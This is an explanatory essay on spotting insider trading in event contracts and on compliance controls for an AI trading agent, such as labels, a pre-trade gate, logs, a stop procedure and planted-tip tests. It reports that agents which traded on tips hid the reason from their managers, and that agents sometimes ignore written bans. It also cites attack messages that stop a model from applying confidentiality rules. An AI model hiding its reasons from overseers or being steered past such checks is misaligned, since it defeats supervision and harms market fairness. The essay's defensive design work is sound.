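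Next, software scores the trades. It gives a high score to a large bet placed shortly before news, particularly from an account that is new, usually bets much less or has never traded the subject before. It also looks at how often the account wins at long odds, which is roughly how the MrBeast editor was caught. If prices are fair, a customer who buys ten unrelated contracts at 20 cents each has a 0.2^10 chance, or about one in ten million, of winning on all of them.

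Shorter streaks are much weaker evidence. The chance of winning five such bets in a row is one in 3,125, so among a million customers who each place five, about 320 would win them all by luck. Related bets should also count as fewer bets. Van Dyke's 13 trades depended on roughly the same operation, so a careful test would treat them almost as one bet. A fair 7.6-cent bet wins about 8% of the time. The timing and one-sidedness of his trades were more suspicious than his success rate.

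The third stage is to match the trader to people with access to inside information. In a share case, FINRA can ask the merging companies who knew about the deal and when, and compare those names with the customers who bought. An event contract often has no company to ask. For a contract on a YouTube channel, the obvious people to check are its staff, who are quick to find through an employer field. That field misses spouses, friends and contractors. For a military raid, the list of people with access may be classified.

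Finally, a person reviews the case for an innocent explanation, such as a public report or a hedge, and may freeze the account and question the customer. If an agent placed the trade, its explanation deserves little weight, because in experiments by Onyame and colleagues, agents that traded on a tip usually hid the reason from their managers. The reviewer therefore needs the agent's original inputs, which the exchange doesn't have.

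Kalshi opened 200 investigations in the year before its February disclosure, and just over a dozen became active cases. Some of the others may have lacked evidence or still been at an early stage, so they were not necessarily false alarms. An independent committee is due to publish quarterly figures on flagged trades, investigations and referrals to the government, which should help outsiders judge how accurate the flags are.

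The CFTC receives those referrals, and it can combine data from several exchanges. If an agent looking for the best price buys 30,000 contracts on one exchange and 30,000 similar ones on another, each exchange sees only half the position. The CFTC announced in August 2025 that it was adopting Nasdaq's market surveillance software, and the new customer files should let it match such trades by customer name. But if the agent divides its purchases between event contracts and shares, FINRA and the SEC hold the share records, and someone has to combine them with the event-contract data.

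### Why most alerts would be false

Insider trading is rare, so even an accurate alert will mostly flag honest traders. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate this.

Suppose an exchange has one million active accounts, and 1,000 of them trade on misappropriated information in a given month. Its software flags 80% of the insiders and 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, which produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Staff then keep only the alerts where the trader's job suggests access to the information. Suppose this check keeps 70% of the flagged insiders and 2% of the flagged honest traders.

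| | Accounts | Flagged by the software | Still flagged after the job check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1,000 | 800 | 560 |
| Honest traders | 999,000 | 9,990 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | | 7.4% | 74% |

The general formula for the share of alerts that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of accounts that belong to insiders, *s* is the share of insiders the software flags, and *f* is the share of honest accounts it flags. When *b* is one in a thousand, reducing *f* improves the share of correct alerts far more than raising *s* does. Catching every insider would raise it only from 7.4% to 9.1%, while halving false alarms instead would raise it to 13.8%.

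The job check greatly improves the alerts, which supports the CFTC's decision to collect employers' names. But 440 of the 1,000 insiders now escape, and 200 honest people remain under suspicion, some only because they bet on an industry they know well. An exchange that froze accounts at the first alert would freeze more than twelve honest customers for every insider.

### When honest agents look like insiders

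Trading agents could make these figures worse, because they normally trade quickly, confidently and in one direction. Suppose a court posts a ruling on its website at 2:00 pm, and the first news report appears at 2:06. Four hundred customers have agents that use the same model and check the court's website every minute. By 2:01 the agents have all bought "Yes" at about 30 cents, and after the news report the price rises to 90.

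If the exchange's software treats 2:06 as the time of the news, it finds 400 accounts that bought the right side five minutes early, many of which had never traded on a court case before. This looks like a leak from the court, but every agent used a public document. The exchange can clear them if it knows when the court posted the ruling and uses that time instead. The posting time is fairly easy to establish for a US court, but much harder if the agents were reading a foreign ministry's website or satellite images.

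The same trades could also cause account-linking software to group accounts that belong to different people. Agents with the same model and similar prompts may send orders of the same size within seconds of each other, much as one person with 400 accounts would. Wang's repeated runs produced different returns from identical inputs, which suggests that the agents' trades would not match exactly, but they could easily be similar enough to trigger an alert. Names, addresses and employers from the customer file would then help to show that the accounts belong to different people.

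If 20,000 of the honest accounts in the illustration belonged to agents like these, and the software flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, false alerts would rise from 9,990 to 11,790 and the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 7.4% to 6.4%. The exchange could make its software less sensitive, but it would then miss more insiders.

A crowd of similar agents can also hide a real insider. If a respected lawyer publicly predicts the ruling a day early, hundreds of agents might buy "Yes" within a minute. A court clerk's agent that has read the draft ruling in her inbox could place the same order in that minute. The exchange might notice her because she works for the court, but a contractor's or flatmate's employer would not give them away. To tell her trade from the others, the exchange would need to know what each agent had read before it bought. It can ask customers for their agents'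 logs, but many people trading at home will not have kept any.

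## Controls for one agent that trades in all three markets

An agent's operator, unlike an exchange, can see what the agent read before placing an order and can use that record to stop the order. The design below is for an investment adviser whose agent trades shares, futures and event contracts. A person trading from home needs far fewer controls, and would get most of the benefit from never connecting one agent to both a work inbox and a brokerage account.

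### An inventory of sources

Michael and colleagues recommend recording, for each restricted data set, where it came from, when it arrived, what the firm may use it for, which securities or strategies it affects, and which people and systems may see it. An operator that also trades futures and event contracts should add whether the information is about its own business and whether anyone at the firm can influence the event it concerns, because either fact can decide whether the agent may trade.

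The inventory helps a broker or adviser show that its precautions were reasonable, as sections 15(g) and 204A require. Most of the cost is lawyers' time spent reading every data licence and confidentiality agreement. The inventory also goes out of date quickly, for example when an employee connects a new mailbox, so the agent's software should reject any source that has no entry.

### Separate stores and models

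Deal papers and clients' orders belong in a store that the trading agent cannot log in to. A traditional information barrier depends on employees obeying it, but *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that an agent without access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. Separate storage is more dependable than a written ban, which agents sometimes ignore. It also supports the firm's defence under Rule 10b5-1(c)(2).

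A model that learns from its users needs the same separation. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) recommends different versions of an internal model for divisions on opposite sides of a barrier. Its example is a shared tool that tells sales and trading staff when the merger team expects to sign a deal. Manabat would allow only closed systems that do not train on what staff enter.

Separating the trading agent from deal folders means the firm has to pay for two systems and the agent loses access to some harmless documents stored in those folders. The separation usually fails because of an unintended permission. *The AI Insider Problem*, by the compliance consultancy ACA Global, warns that a junior employee could get a summary of a confidential board pack from an AI tool that inherited excessive permissions. The consultancy says a tool should never have broader access than the person it supports.

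### Labels that survive a summary

Some restricted information will still get through, for example in a forwarded email. Later controls can identify it by its provenance label. When an agent summarises several documents, the summary should inherit every restriction on any of them. If the firm may not trade on one document and may not send another outside its London office, both limits apply to the summary.

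Models are poor at preserving such limits themselves. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries that one agent writes for another. It scored how well phrases such as "for the scheduler only" survived, from 0 if all were lost to 1 if all survived word for word. The score was about 0.80 when summaries had no length limit and 0.57 when they were limited to 25 words. The facts themselves survived almost intact, so the next agent could receive confidential information without the restriction on its use.

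When the restriction was vague, such as "use discretion", the next agent disclosed the secret in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. An explicit restriction reduced this to under 15%. With a machine-readable list of permitted recipients, neither of the two main models leaked the secret in any of its 48 cases, but when the researchers deliberately corrupted the list, the secret leaked in 44 of 48 cases. A program outside the model should therefore copy the labels, and compliance staff should regularly check that the original labels are correct.

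Strict labels can make an agent much less useful. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps security labels on stored results when later tasks reuse them. Enforcing the labels reduced its success rate on ordinary tasks from 53% to 29%. Most of the drop came from a defence against hackers that blocks actions that depend on untrusted data, so a firm that tracks only confidentiality may see a smaller drop.

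*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that it is also hard to decide how much text one label should cover, because a model processes its whole prompt together. The cautious approach is to treat everything the agent writes after reading a restricted sentence as restricted, but this can soon leave the agent unable to do anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a remedy for untrusted data, in which one model plans the work and another handles the data. The same division could keep restricted text away from the model that chooses trades.

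### A restricted list for each instrument

This agent needs a restricted list of instruments instead of the traditional list of companies, because the same fact can rule out a trade in one market and not in another. A memo about a drug company's takeover would put its shares, options, bonds and related event contracts on the list, and perhaps the shares of similar companies, as Panuwat's case suggests. Proskauer noted after a 2012 SEC staff report that brokers were extending their reviews to credit default swaps, loans, warrants and the components of exchange-traded funds.

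Rough arithmetic helps in deciding whether to restrict a fund. If a company makes up 12% of the fund and the news would move its shares by 10%, the fund should move by about 1.2%, which is probably enough to justify a restriction. If the company makes up 0.5% of the fund, the same news should move the fund by only 0.05%.

The list helps the operator comply with Rules 10b-5, 14e-3 and 180.1, but also blocks some lawful trades. It fails if compliance staff overlook a related instrument or don't know that the information has arrived. Event contracts are especially easy to miss because exchanges constantly list new ones, often without a code that links them to a company. A program should search the wording of each new contract for restricted companies, their products and their executives, and send doubtful matches to a person.

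### A gate that holds the passwords

The agent should never hold the password to a trading account. It should propose each order to a separate program, the pre-trade gate, which checks the order and is the only software that can send it. The gate has to cover every broker, exchange and cryptocurrency wallet, since an agent with direct access to any of them can trade there without being checked.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this check belongs outside the model. If the same model reads an outsider's messages and decides whether a confidentiality rule applies, a well-chosen message can stop it from applying the rule. The paper's external check reduced leaks from one type of attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with this check, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. The tests were about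 privacy, but placing an order is a tool call, much like sending a message.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a program that lets an agent send information only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to see it. A trading gate can apply a similar rule, permitting an order only if every restriction on the agent's inputs allows a trade in that instrument.

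A broker can combine this gate with the automatic checks that the Market Access Rule requires. For an adviser, the gate is part of a reasonable policy against misuse of MNPI. Automatic checks add little delay, but an order that needs a person's decision may wait for hours. Manabat would require human approval of every action an AI selects, which would remove much of the reason to use a trading agent. Sending only doubtful orders to a person seems a better compromise.

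The reviewer should work in compliance, not portfolio management. Reviewing may require reading the restricted document, and a portfolio manager who reads it becomes aware of MNPI, which weakens the firm's defence under Rule 10b5-1(c)(2).

Gates can malfunction like other software. *AI in Compliance Monitoring* (Williams, 2024) describes a Goldman Sachs control that should have suspended disruptive trading in volatile markets but malfunctioned and let it continue. In 2023 the CFTC fined the firm $3 million for this and other failures. An operator should regularly test its gate with orders that the gate ought to reject, and the gate should reject every order if it cannot read the restricted list.

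### Logs, stopping and planted tips

For each order, the log should contain the full prompt, the retrieved documents and memories with their labels, the tool outputs, the model version and the gate's decision. It should store copies of the documents rather than links, because somebody may edit the originals later. Baker McKenzie advises firms in prediction markets to record their reasons and supporting research when they take each position. An agent can write its reasons automatically, but its inputs are better evidence.

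Good logs help a registered firm meet its supervision duties and help any operator show where its information came from. They are expensive to protect because they bring together all the confidential information the agent has read. They can also be incomplete. Williams reports that JPMorgan paid a $200 million CFTC penalty in 2024 over incomplete order data in its surveillance systems. Comparing the log's order count with the broker's each day can catch this problem. For example, if the broker reports 1,204 orders and the log contains 1,198, someone needs to find the six missing orders.

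The stop procedure should reject new orders, cancel pending ones and disconnect the agent before anyone tries to repair it. Knight's technicians tried to repair their router while it was still trading and made the problem worse. A tested stop is part of diligent supervision, and FINRA suggests deciding in advance who may use it. Stopping the agent may leave the firm with a hedge only half in place. The stop can also miss a second copy of the agent that has its own login, which is another reason to keep passwords only in the gate.

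Finally, the operator should test the controls with false tips. It can put a memo about a fictitious merger in the restricted store and ask the agent to research the company. If the agent finds the memo, the separation has failed. The operator should then use a simulated account and put the memo in the agent's prompt to test whether the agent tries to trade on it and whether the gate blocks the order. Some tips should be summaries or sets of harmless-looking facts, because ACA Global advises testing whether a tool can infer restricted information as well as retrieve it.

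A few clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 clean runs, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for tips like those it planted. The tests can miss a failure if the agent recognises the fictitious company as a test, and they need repeating whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the data sources. They also help show that the firm enforces its policies.

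### The decision procedure

The gate runs the following checks on every proposed order:

```
results = [ALLOW]

classify the instrument: security, future or swap, event contract
if the class is unclear: add ESCALATE

for each non-public input linked to the instrument:
    find its source and date
    if either is unknown: add ESCALATE
    if a duty or licence forbids this use, or may do so: add BLOCK
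    else if it is not the operator's own information
            and compliance has not cleared it: add ESCALATE
    else if it is the operator's own, may be material,
            and SEC rules may apply: add BLOCK

if it is an event contract and the operator can influence
        the outcome: add BLOCK
if the venue's rules forbid the trade: add BLOCK

return the strictest result: BLOCK, then ESCALATE, then ALLOW
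```

"Linked" means compliance staff have connected the information to the instrument, as they do for the restricted list. "Cleared" covers data such as satellite images from a vendor whose licence permits trading on them. Clearance should expire because a source's status can change. The date matters because old information is less likely to be material and because compliance staff have to check whether anyone has since published it.

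### An airline's plan to cut flights

On 10 August an airline asks an investment adviser for a loan and sends its plan to cut 10% of its flights from October. The airline intends to announce the cuts on 1 September. The confidentiality agreement lets the adviser use the plan only to decide on the loan, but an employee forwards the plan to a research inbox that the adviser's trading agent can search.

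The agent considers three trades. It could sell the airline's shares short, expecting investors to see the cuts as a sign of weak demand. It could sell diesel futures, which airlines often use as a hedge because diesel and jet fuel prices tend to move together. Or it could pay 20 cents for a "Yes" contract on whether the airline will announce cuts by 30 September.

The gate blocks all three trades because the agreement forbids this use of the plan. The short sale would probably be misappropriation under Rule 10b-5, and the event contract would be misappropriation under whichever regulator's rules apply. The case against the futures trade is weaker. If the airline burns 200,000 barrels of fuel a day, the cuts would save 20,000 a day, or roughly 1% of US jet fuel demand. That may be too little to matter to a futures trader, in which case the plan contains no MNPI about fuel. But the trade would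 still break the agreement, and the adviser could lose a client.

Suppose instead that the agreement forbids disclosing the plan but does not mention trading. Rule 10b5-2 treats a promise of confidentiality as creating a duty. But in 2009, in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, a Texas judge held that promising to keep information secret does not include promising not to trade on it. An appeals court set the decision aside without settling the question. The procedure blocks the order here too, because the duty may forbid the trade.

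When the airline announces the cuts, compliance staff can mark that part of the plan as public. If the plan also includes closing an airport base in January and the airline has not mentioned the closure, the restriction still applies to that part.

### The airline's own hedging desk

The airline's own trading agent has already bought futures to cover all the fuel the airline expected to need from October to December. The cuts reduce that need by 20,000 barrels a day for 92 days, or 1.84 million barrels. The agent therefore proposes to sell 1,840 futures of 1,000 barrels each on 10 August.

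The gate allows the sale because the plan is the airline's own information, no agreement restricts it, and Rule 180.1 lets the airline hedge before the announcement. If the price then falls by 2 cents a gallon, the airline avoids a loss of 1,840 × 42,000 × $0.02, or about $1.5 million, on futures it no longer needs.

The same agent could not buy back the airline's shares if the plan is material to them. It also could not buy the event contract. The SEC's rules may apply because the contract concerns one listed company, and the airline can decide the result by making the announcement.

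| Proposed trade | Adviser's agent | Airline's hedging agent |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's shares | Block: the agreement forbids it | Block: the company may hold MNPI about itself |
| Fuel futures | Block: the agreement forbids it | Allow: a lawful hedge on its own information |
| "Yes" on the announcement | Block: the agreement forbids it | Block: SEC rules may apply, and the airline controls the outcome |

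The airline's result could change if its plan relied on a partner airline's confidential booking data, because the partner's agreement might forbid using that data to trade fuel. The label should show which parts of the plan came from the partner, and the airline may be able to calculate its hedge without them.

### One strict rule or a rule for each market

An operator could avoid much of this complexity by combining the bans from all three markets and applying them everywhere. This policy would block any trade linked to material non-public information. The SEC's rules alone would not be enough, because Rule 180.1 covers attempts and exchanges may ban trading by people who can influence an outcome.

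A strict policy is easier to program, test and explain to staff. It also protects the operator while the courts decide which event contracts are swaps. According to Baker McKenzie, the SEC and CFTC have jointly stated that the SEC may keep jurisdiction over prediction-market contracts involving public companies. A strict policy removes the risk of misclassifying such a contract.

The disadvantage of the strict policy is that it prevents lawful hedging. The airline would have to keep 1,840 unwanted futures for three weeks, gaining or losing about $770,000 for every cent a gallon that the price moved. A refiner might never be able to hedge, because it nearly always knows something non-public about its own plants.

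A separate rule for each market is worthwhile if the lawful trades it permits are worth more than the chance of a serious misclassification times the resulting loss. Suppose an adviser expects to earn an extra $40,000 a year from futures trades that only the CFTC's rules allow. If there is a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs $10 million in penalties, legal fees and lost clients, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, and the strict policy is better. These numbers are illustrative, but most advisers probably have little to gain from separate rules, since the secrets they hold usually belong to someone else.

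The best policy for an airline or refiner is probably the strict one, with a written exception for hedging its own business in ordinary futures and swaps. A separate agent should place those hedges and have access only to the futures account, so that it cannot buy the company's shares or an event contract even if it misunderstands an instruction.

A strict policy needs careful wording. Medivation's broad trading policy helped the SEC argue that Panuwat had breached a duty, and Manabat thinks a policy on AI could similarly support a case against the people who direct an agent. If an airline bans all use of its confidential information in any market but uses that information to hedge every day, it also creates evidence that it doesn't enforce its policies. The policy should therefore include an exception for hedging from the start.

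### When a refusal reveals the secret

Blocking a trade can reveal that the firm has inside information. If a broker's agent normally quotes prices for 1,000 stocks and suddenly stops quoting one, other traders may guess that the broker is working on a deal. A customer who asks the agent to buy that stock and is told it is "restricted" can infer nearly as much.

Lawyers debated a version of this problem in the 1970s. Leonard Chazen argued that an information barrier alone was enough. Lipton and Mazur, in *The Chinese Wall*, replied that the average investor would expect more and that courts might not accept the barrier alone as a defence under Rule 10b-5. They wanted to reinforce it with a restricted list. Firms commonly also use a confidential watch list, which lets compliance staff monitor trading in a company's securities without stopping it.

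A watch list works well for an agent that has not received the information, because the agent can keep trading normally and so reveals nothing. Once the agent has read the information, the firm has to block its orders. The gate should then give the same brief answer for every rejection, whether the cause is a secret, a credit limit or a venue's rule, because an agent that knows the reason might repeat it to a customer or look for a related trade. Shim and colleagues found that agents can disclose confidential facts through what they decline to do, even if they never write the facts down.

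The operator can also block some instruments at random to hide which ones are restricted. If five of the 1,000 stocks are on the restricted list and the gate blocks 50 others, a blocked stock has a 5 in 55, or 9%, chance of being one of the five. The random blocks have to last about as long as real ones, or an observer could identify the real ones by waiting. This is expensive because the operator gives up lawful trades in 50 stocks, and it would be a poor choice for a broker that has promised to quote prices for them. A cheaper option is to fix the agent's list of stocks for each quarter and leave out companies likely to become clients.

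These measures reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. An operator should still prefer a refusal that arouses suspicion to an unlawful trade. An accidental hint is unlikely to be an unlawful tip under *Dirks*, though it may breach a confidentiality agreement.

### Repairing a contaminated agent

If an agent has read something it should not have, the operator should use the stop procedure and preserve the logs before deleting anything. Deletion could destroy evidence that the agent did not use the information, and might look like an attempt to hide that it did. The firm should also keep the agent's existing positions until a lawyer has reviewed them, because selling shares, even just to clear the account, could itself be insider trading.

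How a firm removes inside information from an agent depends on where the information is stored. If it was only in the prompt for one task, ending the session removes it from the model's working context. If the agent saved notes, the firm also has to reset its memory. Suppose the agent read a merger memo on 3 March and the firm discovers this on 10 March. The firm can restore the backup from 2 March, but it will lose a week's legitimate notes. It must also use the provenance labels to find every summary the agent sent to other agents, since any of those summaries could reintroduce the information. Before restarting the agent, the firm should check that it can no longer retrieve the memo.

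Training on MNPI is the hardest problem to fix because the information's influence spreads across the model's weights, where it can affect trades but cannot be removed by deleting a file. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that InvestLM, a model tuned on financial data, had memorised specific events instead of learning general patterns. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove raises an untested theory that training a model on MNPI could itself be misuse, even if no person has seen the information.

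The most reliable repair is to return to a version of the model saved before the restricted data entered training, remove that data and retrain. If the firm tuned a clean general model on its clients' orders last month, this may take a few days. If the orders were in the model's original training data, the firm may have to build or buy another model.

"Unlearning" is meant to avoid that expense by adjusting the model so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted data. The evidence so far does not justify relying on it for MNPI. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on an open model with 8 billion parameters. Content that appeared to be gone at full precision returned when they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to make models cheaper to run. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method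 in which, as unlearning progressed, private information seemed to disappear from the model's ordinary outputs, but a special way of reading the model recovered more and more of it.

Newer unlearning methods may do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that its method kept word-for-word memorisation low after 4-bit compression. But on a set of news articles, the model's score for knowledge of the removed material rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. This matters because an agent can trade on retained information about a coming merger even if it cannot reproduce the memo word for word.

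An operator that tries unlearning should test the compressed model it will use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes another test, in which the operator briefly trains the model on related material and measures how quickly the unwanted knowledge returns. If the knowledge returns faster than in a model that never had the data, some of it was probably still there. The operator should also lock away the old model, because *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) includes attacks that compare the model before and after unlearning to reconstruct what was removed.

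Sometimes the simplest remedy is to pause the model's trading and wait. A model that has received inside information about one merger can resume trading once the companies have announced the merger and compliance staff have confirmed that the model received no other inside information. Waiting works less well for clients' orders, which may never become public and can reveal how those clients will trade next year.
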